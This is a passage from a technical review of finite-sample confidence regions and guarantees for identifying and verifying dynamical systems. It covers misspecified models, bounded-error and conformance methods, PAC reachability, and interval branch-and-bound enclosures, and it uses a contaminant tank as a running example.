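In the decay example, the mean of the measurements contains all the information, so q = 1. At θ* = 1.5, with a perfect starting guess, the theorem's conditions require more than 50,000 measurements. With 400 measurements and a typical mean, the ellipsoid already agreed with the exact interval to within about 0.01, so the theorem's requirement is a poor guide to when the ellipsoid becomes accurate.

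An engineer could compute the derivative bounds over a box that is certain to contain θ*. That box would already be a valid region, which the theorem could only help to shrink. Without such a box, the constants refer to a neighbourhood of the unknown θ*. The expansions are less useful for setting a radius than for explaining why the ellipsoid and the likelihood-ratio region work and how dimension and curvature limit them.

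### Self-concordant losses

Liu and Harchaoui (2023), in *Confidence Sets under Generalized Self-Concordance*, avoid a starting guess by restricting the shape of the loss, which is the quantity that the fit minimises. The loss for each data point must be convex in θ, and its third derivative must be small relative to its second, so that the curvature cannot change abruptly. Logistic regression satisfies this condition. For d parameters and a correct model, their version of the Wald region has the form

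‖θ − θ̂‖²_H ≤ C(d/n) ln(e/δ),

where H is the second-derivative matrix of the average loss at θ̂. They also give a likelihood-ratio version.

If C were 1, the region for two parameters at the 95% level would be only 15% wider than the asymptotic one. But C depends on the tails of the loss's gradient, and the theorem does not give its value. The theorem also requires a minimum n that depends on other unspecified constants and on the smallest eigenvalue of the expected second-derivative matrix at θ*. When the model is wrong, an effective dimension replaces d. Liu and Harchaoui show how to estimate this dimension from data, but the bound still contains C. In their coverage experiments, with 100 observations, they set the threshold by simulating from the known true distribution or by the multiplier bootstrap.

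Nonlinear least squares usually fails the convexity condition anyway. In the decay example, the squared error of a single measurement y has second derivative proportional to

exp(−2θ)(2 exp(−2θ) − y).

For any positive y, this is negative once θ is large enough. When the true parameter is θ* = 1.5, it is negative there for 31% of measurements.

### Rates for dependent data

Measurements of a dynamical system depend on one another, and older bounds often treated n dependent measurements as a much smaller number of independent ones. Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, show that after an initial number of measurements, called the burn-in, the expected squared prediction error of least squares often falls at the same rate as for independent data.

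The noise must have mean zero given the past, and the true function must belong to the model. There is no curvature condition. Instead, the differences between candidate functions and the true one must satisfy

E[average of g⁴] ≤ C(E[average of g²])^α, with α > 1,

along the system's trajectory. This prevents a wrong function from looking right almost everywhere and being badly wrong on rare occasions. The burn-in depends on C, α and a matrix that measures how strongly the future depends on the past. All three depend on the distribution of the unknown system's trajectories, and the rate itself hides numerical constants.

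Even with known constants, a user would need two more steps to obtain a parameter region. The first is to turn the bound on average error into one that holds with 95% confidence, which Markov's inequality would do by multiplying the squared-error bound by 20. The second is to convert prediction error into parameter error. *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) does this with a Łojasiewicz condition, which bounds the parameter error by a power of the prediction error. Its bound holds with high probability, but again only after a burn-in.

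No such condition can hold for the decay example with an unrestricted rate, because large rates give almost identical predictions even when the rates are far apart.

### Pointwise intervals for neural networks

The method of Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori gives an interval for the prediction at a single input x instead of a parameter region. It applies to any differentiable model, including a neural network, fitted by least squares with a penalty λ‖θ‖²/2. Differentiating the condition for a local minimum shows how much θ̂ moves when one measurement changes. Combining these sensitivities with the gradient of the prediction gives an interval width that grows when x is unlike the training data. A program can compute the width without storing the full matrix of second derivatives.

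A concentration inequality for normal noise then turns the sensitivity into a bound. In a linear model with a negligible penalty, the 95% interval is about 2.2 times as long as the exact one. For nonlinear models, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori state three further limits:

- The interval is for the average prediction over repeated data sets, not the true value. The difference between them, the bias, is left out.
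- The user has to supply two constants, v and c, for the tails of the squared sensitivity.
- The fitted parameters must vary smoothly with the noise, so a fit that jumps between local minima falls outside the proof.

The preprint's experiments compare the method with a bootstrap on networks trained to learn smooth random functions. Both v and c were simply set to 1. The new intervals were meant to contain the true function at all test points together with probability 99%, so coverage of individual points should have been close to 100%. The table gives averages over five trials:

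| Inputs | Training points | Coverage, new method | Coverage, bootstrap | Ratio of median widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 99.6% | 62.3% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 89.8% | 56.6% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 96.0% | 82.8% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 89.6% | 83.0% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 84.4% | 31.2% | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 79.6% | 42.2% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 96.0% | 59.2% | 3.0 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 94.4% | 60.8% | 2.8 |

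The new intervals are narrow enough to use, but they may be too narrow, since coverage fell to 80% in one setting. The omitted bias and the guessed constants are likely reasons.

The bootstrap was a weak baseline because it used only ten refitted networks. Even if it reproduced the sampling distribution perfectly, an interval from the lowest to the highest of ten predictions would cover the truth about 82% of the time. Its coverage of 31% was far below that, so the small number of refits explains only part of the failure.

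The experiments were also meant to test predictions where data are missing, by removing every training point whose coordinates all lie between −0.5 and 0.5. With one input, this removes 38% of the points, and the new intervals widened in the gap. With ten inputs, it removes only about one point in 15,000, so those results are little evidence of how the intervals behave in gaps.

An interval for one prediction could be enough to verify a safety property such as a concentration below 0.5 after ten hours, provided the engineer has a proven bound on the bias and valid values for v and c. A property that involves many inputs needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori derive such a bound, which is wider by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, times logarithmic terms.

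## What is guaranteed when no parameter value makes the model true?

Every region so far assumes that some θ* generated the data, but real systems rarely follow a model exactly. Suppose a tenth of the contaminant in the tank clings to sediment and never washes out, so that the true concentration after x hours is

c(x) = 0.9 exp(−0.6x) + 0.1.

The technician does not know about the sediment and fits exp(−θx) to measurements taken after one, two, three and four hours. No removal rate θ reproduces c(x) at all four times, so there is no true parameter for a 95% confidence region to contain.

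### The best-fitting parameter

As measurements accumulate, the least-squares estimate still converges, to the value of θ that minimises Σ (c(x_i) − exp(−θx_i))², which here is 0.48. With 100 measurements at each time and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% ellipsoid typically runs from 0.46 to 0.49, and more data shrink it further around 0.48.

An engineer now asks a verifier to prove that the concentration is below 0.05 after ten hours. The model predicts this for every rate above 0.30, so the verifier issues a certificate. The true concentration is 0.10, twice the limit. The proof is correct for the model, but the model omits the sediment in the real tank.

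The best-fitting value also depends on the experiment. If the technician measured only after one hour, the estimate would tend to 0.52, and if only after four hours, to 0.43. If the model were true, both estimates would tend to the same value, so refitting it to different parts of the data is an easy way to check it. The sandwich estimator, a corrected covariance formula, can restore the ellipsoid's large-sample coverage of the best-fitting value. This helps an analyst who wants that value, but the verifier needs a statement about the tank itself.

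Exact regions have the same problem. In *Facing undermodelling in Sign-Perturbed-Sums system identification* (2021), Carè, Campi and colleagues studied SPS, the sign-flipping method for linear regression, when the model leaves out part of the system. They proved that, under mild conditions, the region shrinks around the limit of the least-squares estimate whether or not the model is correct. They warn that this shrinking looks like growing precision and could do harm if an engineer tunes a robust controller to the region.

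Including unnecessary parameters is safer than omitting necessary ones. If a linear model is correct with three coefficients, it is also correct with five, two of which are zero, so SPS keeps its exact coverage. The confidence region is larger, however, because the same data must determine more unknowns.

### What an empty region reveals

If θ* exists, a valid 95% region is empty at most 5% of the time, so an empty region is evidence against the assumptions at the 5% level. The model may be wrong, the noise may be larger than assumed, or the assumptions may hold and the data may be one of the rare sets that still produce an empty region. The empty region alone does not distinguish these cases, and the verifier should issue no certificate in any of them.

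A non-empty region is much weaker evidence for the model. The ellipsoid, the likelihood-ratio region, the universal region and the SPS region all contain an estimate by construction, so apart from rare ties they are never empty, however bad the model is. Carè and colleagues therefore devised a variant of SPS that keeps exact coverage when the model is correct and is certain to detect a wrong model once there are enough data. At a given sample size, it tends to detect a wrong model but is not guaranteed to.

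Even a region that can be empty may fail to warn. Suppose the technician averages N measurements at each of the four times and keeps every θ with

Σ (ȳ_i − exp(−θx_i))² ≤ 9.49 σ²/N,

where 9.49 is the 95% quantile of the chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom. This region has exactly 95% coverage if the model is true and the noise is normal with σ = 0.1. It is then empty about 2% of the time. With the sediment, it is empty in about one data set in eight for N = 10 and in 96% for N = 100. So with 40 measurements in total, the engineer usually gets a non-empty region, and practically every one of these leads to the false certificate.

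The region's width is also misleading. A worse best fit leaves less room below the threshold, so the region narrows as the model comes closer to being rejected. An unusually small region of this kind can therefore indicate a poor fit rather than a precise estimate.

### Confidence regions with unmodelled dynamics

A true parameter can exist even when the model is incomplete. For example, a linear system's output is a weighted sum of its past inputs plus noise, and an engineer may want to estimate only the first few weights. *Non-asymptotic confidence regions for model parameters in the presence of unmodelled dynamics* (Campi, Ko and Weyer, 2009) extends LSCR, which uses the signs of correlations, to this case.

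Their introductory example is the system

y_t = u_t + 0.1 u_{t−1} + n_t.

The engineer models only the effect of the current input, y_t ≈ θu_t, and leaves out the term 0.1 u_{t−1}. The true θ is 1. The engineer tosses a fair coin to set each input to +1 or −1. For a candidate θ, the method computes the sign of u_t(y_t − θu_t). At the true value, this is the sign of u_t times the sign of 0.1 u_{t−1} + n_t. Because u_t is independent of the earlier inputs and of the noise, the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and is independent of the earlier products. At a wrong θ, one sign tends to occur more often than the other.

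The rest of the test is the usual LSCR comparison over subsets of the data. The noise can have any distribution and any dependence over time, as long as it is independent of the inputs. With 25 data points and noise whose mean was 0.5 instead of zero, Campi and colleagues obtained an exact 80% interval from 0.80 to 1.12. For several weights, the engineer again intersects several regions.

The randomness that the engineer injects replaces assumptions about the noise, but the region covers only the modelled weights. To bound the output, a verifier also needs a bound on the left-out terms, which the region does not provide. The argument also requires linearity to separate the leftover effect from the weights of interest.

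### Bounded-error estimation

An engineer who distrusts the parameters can try to bound the system's behaviour instead. The oldest way to do this drops probability altogether. Bounded-error estimation, also called set-membership estimation, assumes a hard limit b on every error and keeps each θ that is consistent with all the data:

C = {θ : |y_i − f(x_i, θ)| ≤ b for every i}.

If the model is true and the limit holds, C contains θ* with certainty at every sample size, even if the errors are biased, dependent or chosen by an adversary.

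Everything rests on b. For the earlier measurements of 0.60, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.15 after one to four hours, the results are:

| Assumed limit on the errors | Consistent removal rates |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.449 to 0.554 |
| 0.02 | 0.490 to 0.510 |
| 0.01 | none |

An error limit that is too small can make C a narrow, convincing interval without ruling out every parameter value. Normal errors have no hard limit. If the engineer sets the limit at three standard deviations, at least one of 100 independent errors exceeds it 24% of the time, and the guarantee is then void. With a limit of about 3.5 standard deviations, all 100 errors stay within it 95% of the time, so C is an ordinary finite-sample 95% confidence region.

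The limit b can also be increased to allow for a wrong model. If some θ predicts the true concentration to within d, the engineer can use b + d in place of b, and C will contain that θ. But d must hold wherever the verifier uses the model. In the sediment example, the best-fitting curve is within 0.034 of the truth at all four measurement times but is off by 0.094 after ten hours. The engineer cannot learn this from the first four hours of data, so d has to come from knowledge of the tank.

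The size of the sets relative to statistical regions depends on the information each method uses. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets for Control Dynamics via Set Membership* (2023) compares the two on systems with uniform and truncated normal noise, using the smaller of two published least-squares bounds as the baseline. One of these bounds was computed from the true size of θ*, which an engineer would not know.

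For predictions over several steps, bounded-error sets can become enormous. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that encloses all linear models consistent with the data and a noise bound, then computes their combined reachable set. They gave the method the true noise bound. On a five-dimensional system, its sets after five steps had 2.6 times the volume of those from their own probabilistic method when all five noise components were equal, and 47 million times the volume when the components varied independently. The uncertainty about the model multiplies the current set at every step, so it compounds. Raising the number of trajectories from 30 to 200 reduced the volume by only 1.3% in the first case and 16% in the second. The two methods' volumes are not quite comparable, since the bounded-error sets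 cover every possible noise sequence and the probabilistic sets only have to cover 95% of trajectories.

### Enlarging a model until it contains the data

Conformance identification compensates for a wrong model by making it less specific. ConfID, the method of Lützow and colleagues, adds just enough uncertainty to a nominal model to account for every measured run. It estimates how far each uncertain quantity may deviate from its nominal value. For a pendulum, these quantities are the initial angle, initial speed, torque, disturbance and noise.

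"Account for" can mean three things, and stricter relations let more properties carry over from the model to the system:

| Relation | What the model must reproduce | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | each measured output, separately at each time | safety limits on outputs |
| Trace conformance | the whole output sequence in a single run | also properties that link outputs at different times |
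| Simulation conformance | the sequence of internal states as well as outputs | also properties of the states |

A pendulum example shows why the relations differ. A single disturbance moves the pendulum from rest to an angle of either a or −a, where it stays for the next step. The reachable set at both steps is {a, −a}. A jump from a to −a is compatible with these sets, but no run of the model produces it.

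ConfID replaces the nonlinear model with its linearization around the nominal run, so linear programming can find the sizes for all three relations. It then adds enough extra uncertainty to the nonlinear model to cancel the worst possible linearization error. In tests on a simulated quadrotor with large disturbances, coverage of new runs under simulation conformance was about 96% with this step and 70% without it.

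For runs beyond the measured ones, Lützow and colleagues use scenario theory, which bounds how often the solution of an optimisation problem violates a fresh random constraint. With n measured runs and d unknown sizes, the average probability that a new run conforms is at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

The model fails to cover a new run only if adding that run to the n measured ones would change the solution. At most d of the n + 1 runs can have this effect, and each is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of failure is at most d/(n + 1).

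A second bound holds for the specific model obtained, not only on average. For the pendulum with 500 measured runs, it gives more than 99.9999% confidence that a new run conforms with probability at least 95%. Raising that probability to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. These bounds require no assumptions about the noise distribution or the nominal model's accuracy, but the new run must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the measured ones.

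The experiments used a pendulum 5% longer than its model, a quadrotor with 5% more mass and inertia, and recorded data from an industrial robot. Over 2,400 simulated pendulum data sets, coverage fell below the 99%-confidence bound five times, within the 24 allowed. Models fitted for reachset conformance had sets of nearly the same size as those fitted for trace conformance, but they reproduced none of the new output sequences in full. Reachset conformance is therefore not enough for an engineer who needs a property that links different times.

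Lützow and colleagues also compared ConfID with two methods that set aside part of the data to calibrate the sizes. For the quadrotor's reachable sets, ConfID covered at least 90% of new runs in all 50 repetitions, while the other two methods missed that level in up to 12 and up to 16 repetitions. For the robot, ConfID's bound on the linearization error sometimes grew without limit over several steps because the robot's friction changes so abruptly near zero speed.

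In the sediment example, conformance to four-hour runs would not prove anything about the tenth hour. With ten-hour runs, ConfID would have to add enough uncertainty to account for a final concentration near 0.10, and the verifier would then not issue the false certificate.

### Calibrating on held-out trajectories

Other methods first predict a set of trajectories, then check it on new data. They usually guarantee, with confidence 1 − β over the choice of data, that a new trajectory stays inside the set with probability at least 1 − ε. Researchers call this a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee.

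If a 95% parameter region contains θ*, it covers every run that the model allows, including future ones. By contrast, a PAC guarantee with ε = 5% allows up to one run in twenty to leave the set even when the guarantee holds, so the expected number of excursions in a plant's next 100 batches can be as high as five.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compared three ways to get such a guarantee, all of which require independent trajectories from one distribution:

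- The holdout method leaves the set as it is, counts how many fresh trajectories leave it and computes an upper confidence limit for the true rate, as Clopper–Pearson does for a success probability.
- Conformal prediction gives each fresh trajectory a score for how far it strays from the prediction, then resizes the set so that its boundary matches one of the largest scores.
- Scenario optimisation finds the smallest set that contains the sampled trajectories, possibly after discarding a few.

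On a chaotic oscillator, with β set to one in a billion and 1,500 test trajectories, the holdout method gave an upper bound of 2.3% on the miss rate, and conformal prediction gave 2.8%. With 15,000 trajectories, the bounds were 0.7% and 0.8%. Conformal prediction gave looser bounds because its error rate must be fixed in advance. Dietrich and colleagues wanted to use the number of misses seen in the test, so they had to correct for every number that might have occurred. They note that an earlier comparison skipped this correction. They recommend the holdout method for tight bounds and scenario optimisation for finding the set and its guarantee together, and consider conformal prediction mainly useful for repairing a poor initial set.

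Standard conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over calibration data sets. Huang and colleagues calculate that, with 100 calibration trajectories and a 95% target, there is a 43.6% probability that the computed set has less than 95% coverage. The stricter version they use takes the second-largest of the 100 scores instead of the fifth-largest, which keeps this probability below 5%. It needs at least 59 trajectories. Their length doesn't affect this minimum, because a single score summarises each trajectory.

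In *pacSTL*, Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) pass PAC sets to a checker for properties such as "the height never exceeds 1.5 metres". If a property holds throughout the set, the set's guarantee also applies to the property. Their quadrotor passed the check, with a bound of 9.1% on the probability that a flight leaves the set. Calibrating directly on the property gave a bound of 2.2%, but any change to the property would then require new simulations.

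### When the controller changes

A guarantee about trajectories applies to the distribution that produced them, which depends on the starting states, the disturbances and the controller. Engineers often record data with one controller to verify another, and the new controller may drive the system into states that the recorded runs rarely reached.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect on their five-dimensional linear system. One calibration method scored the states by their distance from the mean of the training states, and another by their distance from the model's reachable sets. Their own method scores the prediction error, which is the difference between the actual state and the model's prediction from the same starting state and inputs. It then adds this error to a set that covers all permitted starting states and inputs. The table gives the share of new trajectories that stayed inside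 the sets, with a target of 95%:

| New trajectories | Prediction error | Distance from reachable sets | Distance from mean state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the data | 100.0% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Start at the corners of the permitted set | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Feedback controller | 100.0% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Worst corner and constant extreme input | 100.0% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The prediction error is robust because, for a linear system, it is the sum of two parts. One comes from accumulated noise and has the same distribution under every controller, while the other comes from errors in the fitted model and depends on the states and inputs. If ρ is an upper limit on this second part for all permitted states and inputs, in the same units as the score, then raising the threshold by 2ρ makes the guarantee hold for every controller. The experiments did not use this correction,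 and Huang and colleagues leave estimating ρ from data to future work. A finite-sample confidence region for the system's matrices could provide a value, but the region's error rate would have to be added to β. The robust sets had about six times the volume of the others.

*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) instead limits how far the distribution may move. It builds sets that tolerate a shift of up to R in any trajectory. If turning the old distribution into the new one requires moving trajectories by μ on average, the bound on the probability of leaving the sets rises by at most μ/R, because at most that share of trajectories can move by more than R. With R = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, a bound of 5% becomes 15%. The engineer has to know μ before running the new controller, and an aggressive controller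 can easily make μ too large for the bound to be useful.

A valid parameter region needs no such correction, because its guarantee concerns θ*, which belongs to the system and does not change when the inputs do. If the tank's removal rate is proportional to pump speed, a region computed at one speed can be converted into a region for twice that speed, and the verifier can prove properties of a controller that nobody has yet run. This works only if the model is also true at the new speed. If faster pumping stirs up the sediment, the change cannot be detected from the parameter region, but it would show up in new trajectories recorded at that speed.

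## How is a region turned into a set that a verifier can use?

Most finite-sample regions come from testing one candidate θ at a time, and they may be curved, disconnected or unbounded. Weyer, Csáji and Campi (2013), in *Guaranteed Non-Asymptotic Confidence Ellipsoids for FIR Systems*, note that it is easy to check a particular parameter but not to describe the whole region. A verifier needs an outer approximation, a simpler set (such as a union of boxes) that provably contains every accepted candidate. The larger set keeps the confidence guarantee but may prevent the verifier from proving a true property.

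### Why a grid is not enough

Papers usually plot a region by testing candidates on a grid. Suppose the four tank measurements of 0.60, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.15 have errors of at most 0.02, so that the consistent removal rates run from 0.490 to 0.510. A grid with a spacing of 0.04 has points at 0.48 and 0.52 but none between them, so the region looks empty. A finer grid finds this interval but could miss a narrower one. Parts of a region can also lie outside the plotted range. Hartley's region for the same measurements also contained every rate above 1.81, which a plot that ends at 1.5 does not show.

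Testing points on a grid gives no guarantee and works only for a few parameters, as Kieffer and Walter point out in *Guaranteed characterization of exact non-asymptotic confidence regions* (2014). With 100 values per parameter, two parameters require 10,000 tests and six require a trillion. The tests also prove nothing about the values between grid points unless the analyst knows how fast the test statistic can change there. Interval arithmetic instead computes bounds that hold everywhere in a box.

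### Interval branch and bound

Interval arithmetic works with ranges instead of single numbers. If θ lies between 1 and 2, then exp(−θ) lies between 0.135 and 0.368, and 0.60 − exp(−θ) lies between 0.232 and 0.465. The program rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the result.

The standard algorithm for enclosing a region is called SIVIA, short for "set inverter via interval analysis":

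1. Start with a box that contains every admissible θ.
2. Compute bounds on the test statistic over the whole box.
3. If the bounds prove that the test rejects every θ in the box, discard the box.
4. If they prove that the test accepts every θ in the box, mark it as inside the region.
5. Otherwise, cut the box in half and return to step 2 with each half. If the box is already smaller than a chosen size, keep it as undecided.

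The inside and undecided boxes together form the outer approximation. The inside boxes alone form an inner approximation, which lies entirely within the region.

For example, if the noise in the four tank measurements is normal with σ at most 0.1, the rates with S(θ) ≤ 0.111 form a 97.5% region. Starting from rates between 0 and 4, the first few cuts lead to these boxes:

| Removal rates | Proved range of S(θ) | Result |
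|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.412 to 0.550 | outside |
| 1 to 2 | 0.156 to 0.413 | outside |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.061 to 0.157 | undecided |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.062 | inside |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.200 | undecided |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.199 to 1.892 | outside |

The outer approximation at this stage is [0.25, 1]. Eight more rounds, with 32 boxes in total, narrow it to [0.298, 0.880], with each endpoint within about 0.001 of the true region's.

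The proof covers only the starting box. Kolumbán and colleagues warn that if this box leaves out a separate part of the region, the omission cannot be detected from the result. A change of coordinates can help when the parameter has no upper limit. For example, the fraction of contaminant left after an hour, exp(−θ), lies between 0 and 1, so a bounded box in this coordinate covers every removal rate from zero to infinity.

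Interval bounds are often wider than the true range because the program treats each occurrence of θ as a separate quantity. For θ between 0 and 1, it computes the range of θ − θ as −1 to 1, although the true value is always 0. Cutting the boxes into smaller ones usually tightens the bounds enough, but a formula with many occurrences of θ can require a huge number of cuts. One remedy is the centred form, which bounds a function by its value at the middle of the box plus the range of its slope times the distance from the middle.

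### Enclosing LSCR and Sign-Perturbed Sums regions

The sign-based regions LSCR and SPS depend on counts. For instance, SPS accepts θ if at least q of the m − 1 sign-flipped gradients are longer than the real one. Kieffer and Walter apply SIVIA to such counts in *Guaranteed characterization of exact non-asymptotic confidence regions in nonlinear parameter estimation*. For each box, the algorithm counts the comparisons that hold throughout the box and those that might hold somewhere in it. The box is inside the region if the first count is at least q, and outside if the second is below q.

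They also use contractors, which shrink a box without splitting it. For each comparison, the contractor removes slices of the box where the comparison certainly fails, leaving one smaller box per comparison. It then encloses all the points that lie in at least q of these smaller boxes. Any accepted θ lies in at least q of them, so no part of the region is lost.

Their first example is the tank model a exp(−bt) with both parameters unknown. It uses 64 simulated measurements, true parameter values of 2 and 0.2, and noise with standard deviation 0.1. To enclose the 90% LSCR region, SIVIA started from values between 0 and 5 for each parameter and cut boxes down to a width of 0.005. The contractors helped only with small boxes close to the region.

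The second example has two compartments that exchange material, and the unknowns are two of the exchange rates. The 90% region has two separate parts because swapping the two rates leaves the predictions unchanged. A search outwards from one best fit would find only one of them.

LSCR adds up many products of residuals, and θ appears in every residual, so its interval bounds are loose. Kieffer and Walter suggest rewriting the formulas so that θ appears fewer times, and say that models with many parameters will need efficient contractors.

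### Run times and the number of parameters

In *Guaranteed nonlinear parameter estimation with additive Gaussian noise*, Nicola and Jaulin timed interval methods on a laptop for three problems with two unknowns each. They compared two 99% regions for normal errors with known variance. One limits the sum of squared residuals, and the other limits each residual separately, as in bounded-error estimation.

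| Problem | Limit on the sum of squares | Limit on each residual |
|---|---|---|
| Two exponentials with interchangeable parameters, 1,201 measurements | 839 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Two exponentials with fixed weights, 1,000 measurements | 89 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Position of an underwater robot from its distances to three beacons | 510 seconds | 45 seconds |

The sum-of-squares regions were generally smaller but took 11 to 15 times as long. In the robot problem, the three beacons were almost in line, which made the region banana-shaped. The usual ellipse contained the true position but did not follow the region's curve.

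Computing a guaranteed enclosure of a confidence region does not correct an error in the threshold that defines the region. Nicola and Jaulin used a normal approximation to the chi-square quantile. For 1,000 measurements, this gives a sum-of-squares region with about 98.8% coverage instead of 99%. Using the exact quantile would correct the error.

The computation required rises steeply with the number of parameters. Halving every side of a box produces four boxes if there are two parameters, 64 if there are six and about a million if there are 20. In *Guaranteed characterization of exact non-asymptotic confidence regions in parameter estimation*, Kieffer (2017) computed inner and outer approximations of an SPS region for a linear model with three coefficients, but could compute only outer approximations with 20.

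That 20-parameter calculation relied on the model being linear. In a linear model, each SPS comparison is a quadratic inequality in θ, and rotating the coordinates removes the cross terms, so a contractor can bound each rotated coordinate with little excess. Nonlinear models generally lack this structure. The 20-parameter search started from values between −10,000 and 10,000 for every coefficient, and the maximum width of the final box shrank roughly like 1/√n, the same rate as for the usual ellipsoid.

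### Ellipsoids and mixed-integer programs for linear models

For linear regression, Csáji and colleagues enclose the whole SPS region in an ellipsoid without cutting up the parameter space. The squared length of the real gradient at θ equals

D(θ) = (θ − θ̂)ᵀR(θ − θ̂),

where R is the average of φ_tφ_tᵀ, as before. The ellipsoid then takes three steps:

1. For each random sign vector, find the largest D(θ) among all θ for which the flipped gradient is at least as long as the real one.
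2. Let γ be the q-th largest of these m − 1 maxima.
3. Return every θ with D(θ) ≤ γ.

An accepted θ satisfies the length condition for at least q sign vectors. At least q of the maxima are therefore greater than or equal to D(θ), so D(θ) is at most γ. Each maximum comes from a quadratic problem with one quadratic constraint, which has an equivalent convex form, so the solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum. There are m − 1 of these problems, regardless of the number of parameters.

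*Finite Sample Analysis of Distribution-Free Confidence Ellipsoids for Linear Regression* (2024) proves high-probability upper bounds on the size of these ellipsoids and cites extensions to some systems with feedback. No finite ellipsoid can contain an unbounded SPS region. Carè writes in *A simple condition for the boundedness of Sign Perturbed Sums* that such regions are possible but rare in practice.

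The ellipsoid can be much larger than the region it encloses. *Finite Sample Confidence Regions for Linear Regression Parameters Using Arbitrary Predictors* (Guille-Escuret and Ndiaye, 2024) reports simulations in which ellipsoids around nominal 90% SPS regions contained the true parameters in 96.8% of trials with three parameters and normal noise, and in 100% with ten parameters.

One method describes a region exactly, using linear inequalities and binary variables. It sets aside some measurements and predicts each one with a model of any type fitted to other data. If the noise has median zero, the true value θ*ᵀx lies between the measurement and the prediction with probability at least one half. With 30 held-out measurements, at least 11 of these intervals contain the true value with probability 95%. The region consists of every θ for which θᵀx lies in the corresponding interval for at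 least 11 of the measurements. In simulations, nominal 90% regions had coverage between 89.0% and 91.6%.

A mixed-integer program can then find the largest or smallest value of any linear quantity over the region. Each held-out measurement has a binary variable that enforces its interval when set to 1 and loosens the interval's limits by a large constant M when set to 0. At least 11 of these variables must equal 1. The computation is practical only when few measurements are held out. For a proof, M must come from known limits on the parameters and inputs, because too small a value cuts off part of the region. The region is empty or unbounded whenever there are fewer required intervals than parameters, so 11 intervals cannot bound 12 parameters.

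### What a local optimum does

If a fitting program stops at a local minimum, the consequences depend on how the region uses the fit.

An ellipsoid is centred on the fit, so a fit at the wrong minimum puts the ellipsoid in the wrong place. Even finding the global minimum may not be enough. In Nicola and Jaulin's first problem, swapping the two parameters gives an equally good fit. They drew the ellipse around the fit near the true parameters and noted that an ellipse around the other fit would not contain the true values. An engineer would not know which fit to choose.

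For a likelihood-ratio region, a local minimum raises the threshold. With known σ, the region contains every θ with

S(θ) ≤ S(θ̂) + cσ².

If the program finds a fit with a higher sum of squares than the global minimum, the right side of the inequality that defines the region increases. The resulting region contains the one the global minimum would give, so coverage cannot fall. Searching for the region's edges locally is dangerous, because tracing the boundary outwards from the fit finds only the part connected to it. Branch and bound over the whole parameter range finds every part.

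Interval methods can also find the global minimum with certainty. Kearfott's method in *An Interval Newton Method for Nonlinear Least Squares* encloses all points in a box where the gradient of S could be zero, discards boxes that contain no such point, and shrinks or splits the rest. A simpler variant sometimes discarded boxes that contained such a point, so an interval calculation guarantees its result only if every discarding step has a proof.

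Rank tests that refit each data set, such as the Global-Fit-Gap (GFG) test, stay exact with a local solver, as long as the solver treats the real and artificial data sets alike. A solver that uses random starting points can draw them independently for each data set. But starting all the artificial fits from the real data's best fit would break the equal treatment.

Enclosing such a region is harder than testing one candidate, because a local solver's answer can jump as θ changes. It is easier to define the region by the true minima and bound those. With sign flips, S(θ) is the same for the real and artificial data sets, so GFG only has to compare the minima. It accepts θ if at least q artificial data sets have a minimum no higher than the real one, counting ties as accepted. This leads to different requirements for the two kinds of fit:

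- For the real data, any fit will do. A value above the true minimum can only enlarge the region.
- For the artificial data, the program needs a proven lower bound on the minimum, valid for every θ in the box. A local fit gives only an upper bound, which could wrongly exclude θ*.

The second requirement means solving a global optimisation problem in every branch-and-bound step. The Residual-Perturbed Gradient test, which compares gradients without refitting, avoids this because its statistic has an explicit formula, but its region includes spurious parts around other stationary points.

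### Proving a property without tracing the region

A verifier can sometimes check a requirement without an accurate outline of the region. Jaulin and Walter (1993), in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*, treat requirements on a system, such as stability, as inequalities on the parameters, in addition to those from the data. A verifier can instead search the region for a parameter value that violates the requirement. It discards a box if the box is outside the region or if the requirement holds throughout it. If no boxes remain, the requirement holds over the whole region.

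Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the tank's concentration is below 0.1 after ten hours, with a known starting concentration of 1. The property holds for every rate of at least 0.25, since exp(−2.5) is 0.082. Rates from 0 to 0.25 are outside the 97.5% region. This completes the proof, so the engineer doesn't need to find the region's edges at 0.30 and 0.88.

When a proof fails, the inner approximation helps explain why. If the property fails at a θ inside the inner approximation, that θ is in the confidence region, so smaller boxes will not produce a proof. The engineer then needs more data or a safer design. If violations appear only in undecided boxes, more computation may still produce a proof.

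### Following boxes through differential equations

Most dynamical models have no formula for the state at a later time. Validated integration encloses the solution of a differential equation for every parameter value in a box, including the numerical error. For a system x′ = g(x, θ), with the current state in a box X and the parameters in a box P, one step of length h works as follows:

1. Guess a larger box B for the states during the step, and check that X + [0, h] · g(B, P) lies inside B. If it does, a fixed-point theorem guarantees, for smooth g, that every solution stays in B throughout the step.
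2. Expand the solution as a Taylor series in time, and bound the remainder using B. This gives a tighter box for the state at the end of the step.

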